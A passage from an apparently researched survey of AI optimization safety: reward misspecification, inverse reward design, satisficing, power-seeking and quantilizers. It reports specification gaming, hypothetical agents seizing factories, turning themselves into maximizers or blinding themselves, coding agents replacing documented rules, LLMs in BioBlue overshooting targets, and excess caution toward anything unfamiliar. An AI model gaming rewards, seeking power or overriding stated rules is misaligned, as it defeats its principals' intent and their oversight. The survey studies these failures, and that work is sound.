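| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, so it passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of them. It then causes a crash. In general, if people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass unless the test allows no disagreement. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 states, and an error about one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

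The result is milder when people are easier to please. If they considered 200,000 of those states perfect, a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about all of them and at least one other, so it could not pass a test that allowed disagreement on less than about 19 per cent of states. This favours instructions that many different outcomes would fully satisfy, although an agent that passes may still bring about a mediocre one.

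When states vary continuously, as the positions of objects do, Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough. Suppose an agent passes if its values are almost always within a small margin of people's, over test cases drawn from any probability density. An agent can always pass with people's values plus a spike at the worst state, which makes that state its favourite, because the spike can be too narrow for the test to exclude. A powerful optimizer with these values will still reach the worst state.

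Their last version, for a limited range of possible states, concerns agents that value everything people value but weigh it differently. Such an agent ends up somewhere on the efficient frontier, where one attribute can rise only if another falls. They prove that for every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, some such agent would aim for it. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

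The same can happen with happiness and beauty. An agent whose reward is 20x + y values both attributes but still drives beauty to zero. When beauty is at zero, one unit of happiness takes as many resources as 19 units of beauty, so any weight of 19 or more on happiness has this result. A principal who mentions everything that matters can still get a bad result if the weights are wrong. But the agent avoids pure waste, and the total can't fall below 4.25.

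Cross and colleagues say they prove only that catastrophic values can pass, not that training is likely to produce them. The spike is artificial, and they expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each set of values. They still favour designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, rather than relying on tests before deployment.

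### Treating the reward as evidence

In all these theorems, the agent takes the reward as the definition of what to pursue. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should instead consider why the designer wrote that reward. Designers write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind, so a reward is good evidence of what its designer wants in those situations and weak evidence of what the designer wants in any others. The paper compares this to the way listeners interpret a sentence in light of what the speaker could have said.

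In their model, a reward is a set of weights on features of the world, such as how much grass a robot crosses. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ the setting the designer had in mind. The robot works out φ̃, the average features of the behaviour that w̃ leads to in M̃, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of the candidate w. w·φ̃ is how good the behaviour would be if w were the true reward, and β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer might have written. A candidate gains probability if, were it the true reward, the designer's choice would be good compared with the alternatives.

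Suppose Alice designs a robot to reach a target, expecting only grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. No behaviour in Alice's setting involved lava, so the amount of lava is zero in φ̃ and under every other reward she might have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the calculation, and the robot's prior over that weight doesn't change.

What the robot does next depends on how it handles that uncertainty. Suppose it considers three weights for lava equally likely. A short route across one patch of lava is worth 6 plus that weight, and a detour is worth 4:

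| Weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| +10 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |
| Worst case | −4 | 4 |

Being uncertain about the reward isn't enough to protect a robot, because it still drives across the lava if it maximizes the average reward across the reward functions it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get it to take the detour by having it choose the route with the best worst case.

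"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. Robots that took the reward literally entered lava squares much more often than those that used inverse reward design, which reliably avoided lava in the simple versions.

In one version, two sensors had always agreed during training, but on the test map some squares registered as target on one and grass on the other. The literal robot headed for those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected. In a harder version, the cautious robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and it still mostly avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot went wrong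 because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned using the classifier's labels rather than the 50 numbers.

The worst-case rule also needs a point of comparison, since a reward has no natural zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and the average behaviour from the training setting worked best. With that comparison, a robot that is unsure tends to do what it would have done in situations the designer knew about, much as a listener falls back on the normal range.

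The method can also supply a missing amount, although Lavaland doesn't test this. Suppose a gardener rewards a robot for every litre of water it gives a bed of tomatoes, having only considered amounts up to 20 litres a day. More water might always be better, or it might be better only until the roots rot, which could happen above 21 litres or above 25. All three possibilities explain the reward equally well, because they differ only above 20 litres. A robot that takes the reward literally floods the bed. One that considers all three possibilities and plans for the worst stops at 21 litres, just past the range the gardener had in mind.

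### What the remedy costs

Z̃(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every reward the designer might have written, and each of those is a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, such as checking a random sample of rewards, but still described planning as a bottleneck, and Lavaland is tiny compared with a national economy.

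The method also depends on which candidate rewards the robot starts with. If none of them accounts for rotting roots, inference won't make it stop watering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that represents terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Its candidates are weighted sums of those amounts, and probably none comes close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, also requires a prior over true rewards and a practical way to update it. The original model further assumes that designers make random errors, but real designers may repeat the same mistake.

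Excessive caution is the most serious problem for a principal who wants something new. In the last candidate in the lava table, the unfamiliar terrain is worth 10, but the robot still avoids it because it can't tell valuable terrain from lava. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will never find a better method than the ones its designer already knew. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer. In the garden, one question about what happens above 20 litres could settle the matter, if the gardener knows.

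### Language models and missing requirements

Language models don't run this calculation, but people can tell them to treat an instruction as evidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, 56 per cent of the first instructions left out something the job turned out to need. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

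Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. In one task, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The user doesn't know that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. An agent can find this in the shop's records. In each task, the partial instruction covers at most two of the five requirements, and the agent can discover the rest from files or experiments.

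Eight of the twelve models in the study, which Liu and colleagues class as frontier models, lost between 53 and 67 percentage points of success when they received the partial instruction instead of a full one. Success means meeting all five requirements. These are the figures for four of them:

| Model | Full instruction | Partial, first attempt | Partial, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
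| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

Between attempts, a simulated user complained about one visible consequence, such as a double charge. The models often fixed that instance without finding the rule behind it. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than to follow it literally, raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. Asking three of the models to write a plan first didn't raise any of their success rates.

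Most failures came from poor use of evidence. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own, and in 21 it never fixed a problem that its own test had revealed. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so stronger models may do better.

TiGanEval tests for missing requirements, not missing amounts. Each of its requirements has one correct answer somewhere in the project, whereas no file records how much darker a designer wants a colour. The two problems overlap a little in the research tasks, where some unstated requirements concern ranges and budgets. On their first attempt at these tasks, the frontier models scored 30 to 66 per cent of what they scored with full instructions, compared with 56 to 81 per cent on the software tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a program often fails visibly when it breaks a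 requirement, but that an experiment with the wrong range runs without any error.

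## Agents given a threshold: satisficing and its failures

A robot that treats its reward as evidence stops near the range its designer had in mind because it is uncertain about outcomes beyond it. A simpler remedy, called satisficing, is to give the agent a level at which to stop, so that "as much as possible" becomes "at least this much". Herbert Simon used the term to describe people, who seldom have the time or information to find the best option, but AI researchers have asked whether machines that satisfice would be safe.

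### How the level moves

Suppose the flats in a city are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. A tenant views them in random order and takes the first that reaches an aspiration level.

| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average quality of the flat taken |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 90 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 |

Raising the level from 90 to 99 takes 90 more viewings and gains 4.5 points. The tenant doesn't need to know these figures to choose a sensible level. In Simon's account, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a tenant who starts at 99 and sees twenty unsuitable flats will probably settle for less.

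The economist Reinhard Selten extended this to several goals at once. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) describe his theory in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*. Each goal has its own level and a place in an order of urgency. If an option meets every level with room to spare, the agent raises the level of the most urgent goal by one step. If an option meets every level with no room to spare, the levels stay the same. If no option meets them all, the agent lowers the level of a goal chosen in advance. For example, a tenant might accept a longer commute before giving up a second bedroom.

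### Three agents with the same threshold

"Get at least nine paperclips" could describe three quite different machines:

- A search-and-stop agent considers plans one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. This is closest to Simon's idea.
- An expected-value satisficer accepts any plan whose average result reaches the threshold.
- A probability maximizer looks for the plan with the highest chance of reaching the threshold.

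Suppose there are four plans, each of which either works completely or produces nothing:

| Plan | Average number of clips | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| Bend nine clips by hand | 8.91 | 99% |
| Order ten from an unreliable shop | 9 | 90% |
| Enter a lottery for 200 clips | 10 | 5% |
| Seize a factory and make 1,000 | 999.9 | 99.99% |

If "good enough" means being at least 95 per cent sure of nine clips, the search-and-stop agent bends the clips by hand or seizes the factory, depending on which it considers first. The expected-value satisficer rejects making the clips by hand, because that plan yields just under nine on average. It accepts any of the other plans, including the lottery, and has no rule for choosing among them. The probability maximizer seizes the factory.

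The three are easy to confuse because the same formula can describe more than one of them. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's aspiration level with a function that equals 1 above the level and 0 otherwise. A search-and-stop agent can use that function as a test and take the first plan that passes. But the function's average is the probability of passing, so an agent that maximizes the average is a probability maximizer.

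The result also depends on whether the agent applies the threshold before or after averaging. One reader of an essay on satisficers points out that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips has an average of ten, which is enough for an expected-value satisficer. If the agent counts at most nine clips in any outcome before averaging, the gamble is almost worthless. An agent that maximizes this capped average would rank the four plans in the table exactly as the probability maximizer does.

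### Turning into a maximizer

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) is about expected-value satisficers that can rewrite their own code. A maximizer gets at least as many paperclips on average as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold by carrying out a plan, it could also reach it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self. This may be easier when the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

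A reader of the essay supplied an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A game show begins with a coin toss. A contestant who loses the toss gets eight clips, and one who wins is offered nine but gets ten by refusing them. A satisficer with a threshold of nine will accept the nine, so before the toss it expects an average of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 clips. A maximizer would refuse the nine, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the threshold.

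The example needs a threshold above 8.5, since a contestant content with 8.5 has nothing to gain. Armstrong replies that a satisficer that is already content will do nothing, so a useful one must sometimes be short of its threshold. The contestant could also decide on a whole strategy before the toss, including refusing the nine clips, without rewriting anything. It would still resemble a maximizer, at least in this game, but where several strategies reach the threshold, such an agent can choose a modest one.

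The argument has less force against the other two designs. The probability maximizer is already a maximizer, but of its chance of getting at least nine clips. That chance is 50 per cent whether it accepts or refuses the first offer, so it gains nothing from a change. It even has a reason to avoid becoming a clip maximizer. Given a choice between a certain 20 clips and a 90 per cent chance of an astronomical number, a clip maximizer would gamble, which would lower the chance of getting at least nine from 100 per cent to 90.

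A search-and-stop agent's choice of plan depends on the order of its search. It never considers rewriting itself if it finds an adequate ordinary plan first, but if it considers rewriting itself first, the threshold gives it no reason to reject the idea.

All three designs could also build a separate machine to collect clips. The machine might keep collecting after its builder has enough, because the threshold limits only what the builder tries to achieve. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to forbid every variant of this plan. That seems too strong for an agent that considers ordinary plans first, but its safety then comes from the order of the search rather than from the threshold alone.

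### Counting the paperclips again

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised another problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent told to make a fixed number of paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, because it might have miscounted or its camera might be faulty. It could therefore keep checking, using ever more resources.

Suppose nine paperclips are worth £100 to the principal and the agent is 99 per cent sure it has made them. Each inspection costs £5 and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

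| Inspections | Confidence | Value of the latest inspection to the principal | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | | £0 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 90p | £5 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 9p | £10 |
| 3 | 99.999% | under 1p | £15 |

The first two inspections together raise the probability from 99 to 99.99 per cent, which is worth 99p to the principal, and they cost £10. The probability maximizer still makes them because its score doesn't include money. It then makes a third and a fourth, and every later inspection still has some value to it. The search-and-stop agent needs only 95 per cent and already has 99, so inspections have no value to it and it makes none.

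The expected-value satisficer behaves more oddly. If the clips are either all there or all missing, a 99 per cent chance of nine gives an average of 8.91, and no number of inspections can raise that to nine. But adding a tenth clip at the same confidence raises the average to 9.9, which meets the threshold, so the agent stops. Bostrom's objection therefore applies mainly to probability maximizers.

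One fix is to subtract costs from the score. The probability maximizer would then skip even the first inspection, which brings in 90p and costs £5. This works for costs the designer has listed, but an agent that can check its clips using electricity nobody charges for will keep checking. The designer could instead have the agent treat all probabilities above 99 per cent as equal, which in effect gives it a stopping point like the search-and-stop agent's.

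Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold also causes trouble. In reply to a reader, Armstrong notes that an agent which must never let its expected result fall below the threshold could blind itself or switch itself off, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

A more hopeful reply is that extreme plans are often unreliable. Seizing a factory provokes opposition, so a polite request for nine clips might well succeed more often. The table above is based on the assumption that the seizure almost never fails, which is plausible only for a very powerful agent. A probability maximizer may therefore behave modestly until it is powerful enough that extreme plans are more likely to succeed than modest ones.

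### Keeping options open

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start from a simplified game of Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. They ask what he does under most ways of assigning values to these three endings, and count keeping more endings within reach as a form of power.

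Take the values 10, 5 and 0, which can be shared among the endings in six ways, and an agent that picks at random among endings worth at least 5:

| Value of dying | Ways of assigning the values | Acceptable endings | Chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Death and one fruit | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | Death and one fruit | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2 | Both fruits | 0 |

The satisficer's average chance of dying is one third. A maximizer would die in two of the six cases, which is also one third. The two match because any rule that depends only on the values gives each ending the same chance when averaged over all the assignments. The average chance of dying therefore depends on how many endings require survival. With 99 kinds of fruit, it would be 1 per cent for both the satisficer and the maximizer.

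Turner and Tadepalli prove results of this kind for many decision rules, including satisficing ones. The results rely on a property they call retargetability, which roughly means that changing which outcomes have which values can switch the agent from the smaller group of outcomes to the larger one. An expected-value satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans has this property, and so does a probability maximizer whose target can be any of the endings.

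A search-and-stop agent can avoid the tendency to stay alive. If it always considers death first and accepts it when it is worth at least 5, it dies in four of the six cases, which reverses the tendency. In a real machine, the first option might be to do nothing or to hand control back to a person. This makes the agent less useful, since one that readily accepts doing nothing won't make many paperclips. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable training methods will also be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct at many different tasks.

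The count treats every assignment of values as equally likely, but no principal chooses a goal that way. It also shows only that the agent tends to keep its options open, and avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man to do so is very different from seizing a factory. Still, a threshold by itself doesn't remove the tendency.

### The right amount by the wrong means

A threshold on the aggregate specifies how much it should rise, but not how. In the invented economy with three ways of raising GDP, rearranging the accounts meets a threshold of 2 per cent just as well as ordinary improvements do. A modest threshold can at least still be met in the presupposed way.

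Designers can narrow the agent's choice by also setting thresholds for other quantities. Armstrong thinks this makes no real difference, since an agent can combine several thresholds into one by looking only at the quantity that falls furthest short. That is mathematically correct, but a reader makes the good practical point that the more minimums an agent must meet, the harder it becomes to meet them all while ruining something nobody listed.

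Hegelich and colleagues add floors that the agent may not trade away. Their small model judges actions proposed for computer systems and rejects them all if each would breach a floor, which it did in all 80 tests of this kind. An ordinary model did equally well on these tests when given the option "none of these". Their model did better than the ordinary one when the researchers moved the floors, but it still gave the right answers before and after the change in only 24 of 48 cases. The ordinary model never adjusted.

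If the principal gave no threshold, someone still has to choose one. Selten's theory describes how thresholds change but not where the first ones come from. Hegelich and colleagues have the operator supply them. An agent without such an operator could take a threshold from the normal range, or work one out from the purpose of the request, as a café manager can do using the price of milk. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) warns that the two sides may base their thresholds on different information, and that these may need to change as conditions do.

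Letting the agent raise its own level is risky. Suppose it starts with a target of 2 per cent annual GDP growth and adds half a point after each success. In the fourth year it aims for 3.5 per cent, which is more than ordinary improvements can supply in the invented economy, so it turns to longer working hours. By raising its level after every success, the satisficer has become a slow maximizer. For a directional instruction, it seems safer to let the agent lower the level when the evidence calls for it, but require the principal's consent to raise it.

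### A level out of reach

Lowering the level matters because an impossible one can make results worse. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of a reward. It gives each option the value

(share of past trials spent on the option) × (average reward so far − S),

where S is the aspiration level, and picks the option with the highest value. If one option beats S, more trials make it look better, and the agent settles on it. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, and those of rarely tried options are closest to zero. The agent therefore keeps returning to whatever it has neglected.

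Suppose one option pays 1 unit 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time. When S is out of reach, the agent divides its trials so that the two values stay about equal, which gives these long-run results:

| Aspiration level S | Share of trials on the better option | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | nearly 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.56 |
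| 10 | 52% | 0.51 |

An agent can perform worse when the principal sets the threshold too high. At a threshold of 10, the agent treats both options as failures and hardly distinguishes between them. At a threshold below 0.2, it may settle on the worse option and never look further.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options whose chances of reward were random. When the threshold S was midway between the best option and the second best, the agent's losses stayed low compared with always choosing the best option. With S at 1, they grew steadily throughout the simulation. The researchers then let the agent lower S towards the best average it had seen as evidence built up that the other options were no better. This greatly reduced the losses, although the mathematical guarantee for a well-chosen fixed threshold doesn't cover the adjustable one.

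An unreachable level can also encourage gambling. In foraging studies cited by Shinriki and colleagues, animals that expect to fall short of the food they need tend to prefer variable sources, while animals with enough prefer reliable ones. A bird that needs 10 units to survive the night is better off with an even chance of 0 or 16 than with a certain 8. An agent that maximizes its probability of reaching a threshold would make the same choice. The gamble makes sense for the bird, but narrowly missing a growth target isn't fatal, and a country would usually prefer the certain 8.

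### One target and two

Language models can be given a threshold in plain words, without a built-in formula for satisficing. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini would keep to such a threshold. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task.

In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. At each step it chose how much to consume, which raised the quantity, and then a random disturbance moved it up or down by a few units. If the quantity was too high, the model should consume nothing and wait. Both models mostly managed this task.

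Another task had two quantities, each with a target of 100. They didn't affect each other and supplies were unlimited, so a model could have succeeded by solving the simple task twice. Both models often began well and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities close to 100 for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second when it was already too high, and that quantity finished 227 units above its target. In another run, it raised its consumption by 5 units at a time until it was consuming 325 units in a single step. The second quantity ended 10,978 units too high, while the first was 3 units off.

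The models could see the rewards in the task, which fell as a quantity moved away from its target. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, notes that the models' behaviour did not change when the rewards turned negative. This failure differs from the ones that Armstrong and Bostrom describe because these models stopped following the instruction. A probability maximizer would have stayed near 100, because the score rewarded that.

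One suggested explanation is that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own recent answers. After 15, 20 and 25, it would answer 30 regardless of the target. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours this explanation but calls it an open question why it happens only with more than one objective. The models saw the full history of their answers but needed only the current levels to choose the right action, so hiding the history would be a good test.

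The paper gives selected runs and no overall failure rates, so it doesn't show how common the drift is. Some runs went well to the end. In their online account of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that a model usually didn't recover once it went wrong.

Both models are also small and, by the standards of late 2026, old. Nobody seems to have rerun the experiments on current models, though Pihlakas set out a plan in June 2025 to vary the model, the wording and the length of the history. The nearest evidence comes from *EcoGym* (2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on other tasks. It describes an agent that alternated between paid work and restoring its energy, so at least one newer system could attend to two needs over a long task. However, that task had no target the agent could overshoot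 by thousands of units.

A principal who has a threshold can enforce it in code instead of relying on the model to keep to it. In the two-quantity task, a separate one-line program that blocked consumption whenever a quantity was above 100 would have prevented the runaway increases.

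## Quantilizers and aspiration sets: two designs that stop short of the maximum

An agent with a threshold may accept any plan that reaches it, including the most extreme one available, and someone still has to choose the threshold. A quantilizer needs no threshold because it picks at random from the higher-scoring portion of what people ordinarily do. An aspiration-based agent does need levels, but they can be upper limits as well as lower ones, so doing too much can also count as failure.

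### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. The agent

1. starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person in the same position would take it,
2. ranks the actions by how well it expects each to achieve the stated goal, and
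3. keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability.

If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that people sometimes take.

Suppose a finance ministry has a record of 1,000 growth plans from similar countries and can forecast how much each would add to GDP growth in a year:

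| Number of plans | Means | Added growth |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Ordinary improvements | under 1 point |
| 300 | Ordinary improvements | 1 to 2 points |
| 95 | Ordinary improvements | 2 to 3 points |
| 4 | Longer working hours | 4 to 5 points |
| 1 | Rearranged accounts | 30 points |

A maximizer rearranges the accounts, whereas a quantilizer with q at 0.1 picks from the best 100 plans and so has a 95 per cent chance of choosing ordinary improvements that add 2 to 3 points. Its target and means come from the record, which shows how large a rise usually is and how countries usually bring one about, so nobody had to specify either. In a country that was catching up quickly, the record would contain larger rises and the agent would aim higher.

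However, a quantilizer picks from the top of the normal range, which isn't always what the principal wants. Suppose café managers who raise their prices choose 1 per cent half the time, 3 per cent four times in ten and 10 per cent one time in ten. If the agent ranks rises by size, it always chooses 10 per cent with q at 0.1, and chooses it one time in five with q at 0.5. The café's owner would do better to have the agent rank rises by expected profit over several years, which accounts for the customers who leave.

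### The bound on harm

Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a. The quantilizer gives a probability of γ(a)/q to each action in the top fraction and zero to the rest, except that an action on the boundary may get something in between. So for every action,

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

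expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous and q is 0.1, a quantilizer's risk of disaster is at most one in 1,000. The risk reaches that level only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top tenth. If the disastrous plans are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays at one in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, since a single disastrous plan at the top of its ranking makes disaster certain.

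The agent never uses c in its calculations, so the bound also covers kinds of harm the designer hasn't thought of. Taylor proved that no other rule scores higher on the stated goal while keeping the same protection. If nobody knows where the harm lies, any action the agent makes more than 1/q times as likely might be the one that does all the damage, so every action needs the same cap. Under those caps, the agent scores highest by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the caps allow, which is what a quantilizer does.

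The cap also helps with the problem of satisficers that turn themselves into maximizers. MIRI points out that building a maximizer would be bizarre for an ordinary person, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it. But *Embedded Agency* notes that if a quantilizer does build a new agent, it has no special reason to make that agent a quantilizer too.

### Choosing q

*Embedded Agency* compares the fraction to a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The earlier example of 10,000 equally likely plans shows this. About 4,000 are improvements worth 1, and one exploits a loophole, so it gets the highest reward but has a true value of −50.

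| q | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.025% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 10% | −4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −50 |

Marklund and colleagues studied an agent that is penalized for departing from its starting mix of plans. Under strong pressure, it made the loophole about 8,500 times as likely. The penalty applies to the whole mix, so a high enough reward can outweigh it for a single plan. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 can't make any plan more than ten times as likely, whatever its reward.

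Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formula that can help to choose q. If ordinary actions do at most k units of hidden harm on average, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

(average stated reward of the top fraction q) − k/q.

Suppose the rewards of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction q then has an average reward of 100 − 50q, and the guarantee is highest when q is the square root of k/50.

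| Average hidden harm k | Best q | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 12.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should imitate ordinary actions more closely the greater the hidden harm those actions do. Carey's *When to use quantilization* adds that imitation is best when the reward barely differs between actions, because the agent then has little to gain from being selective.

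But k is hard to measure when the harm is rare and severe. A disaster that follows one ordinary plan in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a record of 1,000 plans.

### Where the bound stops helping

The bound compares the agent with the base distribution, so it is only as reassuring as that distribution. Carey assumes that a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but doesn't often make it while demonstrating the task. This assumption can fail for real records. Officials in Liaoning, for example, faked fiscal data for several years. An agent that learned from their conduct and ranked plans by reported growth would probably have faked figures even more often.

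Even well-meant actions can have large accidental effects. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, so the average effect is zero. If the top tenth all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time. The bound permits this because the average harm, ignoring the good, was already 500. Carey shows that if unstated effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitating or maximizing has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

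Risk accumulates over repeated choices. If each decision carries a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions is 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a person whose risk per decision is one in 10,000. The risk can grow by a larger factor when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a dangerous scheme takes three steps, and people take each step one time in 100, independently of the others, so they complete the scheme one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q at 0.1 may take each step one time in ten, which would make the whole scheme 1,000 times likelier.

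Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps restores the tenfold limit. But *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* warns that the number of possible policies grows exponentially. With two actions in each of 100 situations, there are about 10³⁰ policies to rank. An agent can instead rank a few thousand plans drawn from the base distribution, provided that q isn't tiny and someone can supply plans for the whole task.

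A quantilizer also can't choose a plan that nobody ever uses. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, q has to be around one in a million for the agent to have a good chance of choosing it. The bound then allows a million times the ordinary harm, which is no protection if one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous. The design therefore suits instructions like "do this somewhat better than usual" but is a poor fit for unprecedented goals.

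Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a reward that differed from what the designer wanted:

- A car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but its reward was for moving right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A hopping robot had to travel, but its reward was for leaning forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell.
- A pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its reward was the score alone. The maximizer trapped the ball.

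The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring recordings of human players, did better than the maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 was much better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The pinball result was surprising because pinball was the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey points out that the agents had only samples of human play and learned to copy the best ones imperfectly, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

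### Close relatives in language models

LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one researcher says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Developers of language models use a method similar to quantilization, called best-of-N. The model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N, so the method makes no answer more than N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote just one. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.1.

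*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, the last of which gets a high score it doesn't deserve:

| Answer | Chance that the model writes it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

An unselected answer has an average acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the best of four raises this to 0.84. Choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because C appears in 87 per cent of batches and always scores highest. A true quantilizer with q at 0.1 would return C 20 per cent of the time and A the rest, for an average of 0.80. To approximate it, the system could write 1,000 answers and choose at random from the top 100. Writing more answers wouldn't make C more likely, as long as the system still chose from the top tenth.

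*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another remedy for best-of-N. Scoring models are often accurate only for typical answers, so the method subtracts a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. This can work with a large N, but only if the system can recognize which answers are unusual, which a quantilizer does not need to do.

### Aspirations on several quantities

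*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) starts from what the principal finds acceptable instead of what people usually do. Its agent tracks several quantities, and more of a quantity need not be better. The principal specifies an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of expected totals. For example, the instruction "Buy ten oranges or apples, in any mix, for at most €1 each" describes such a set.

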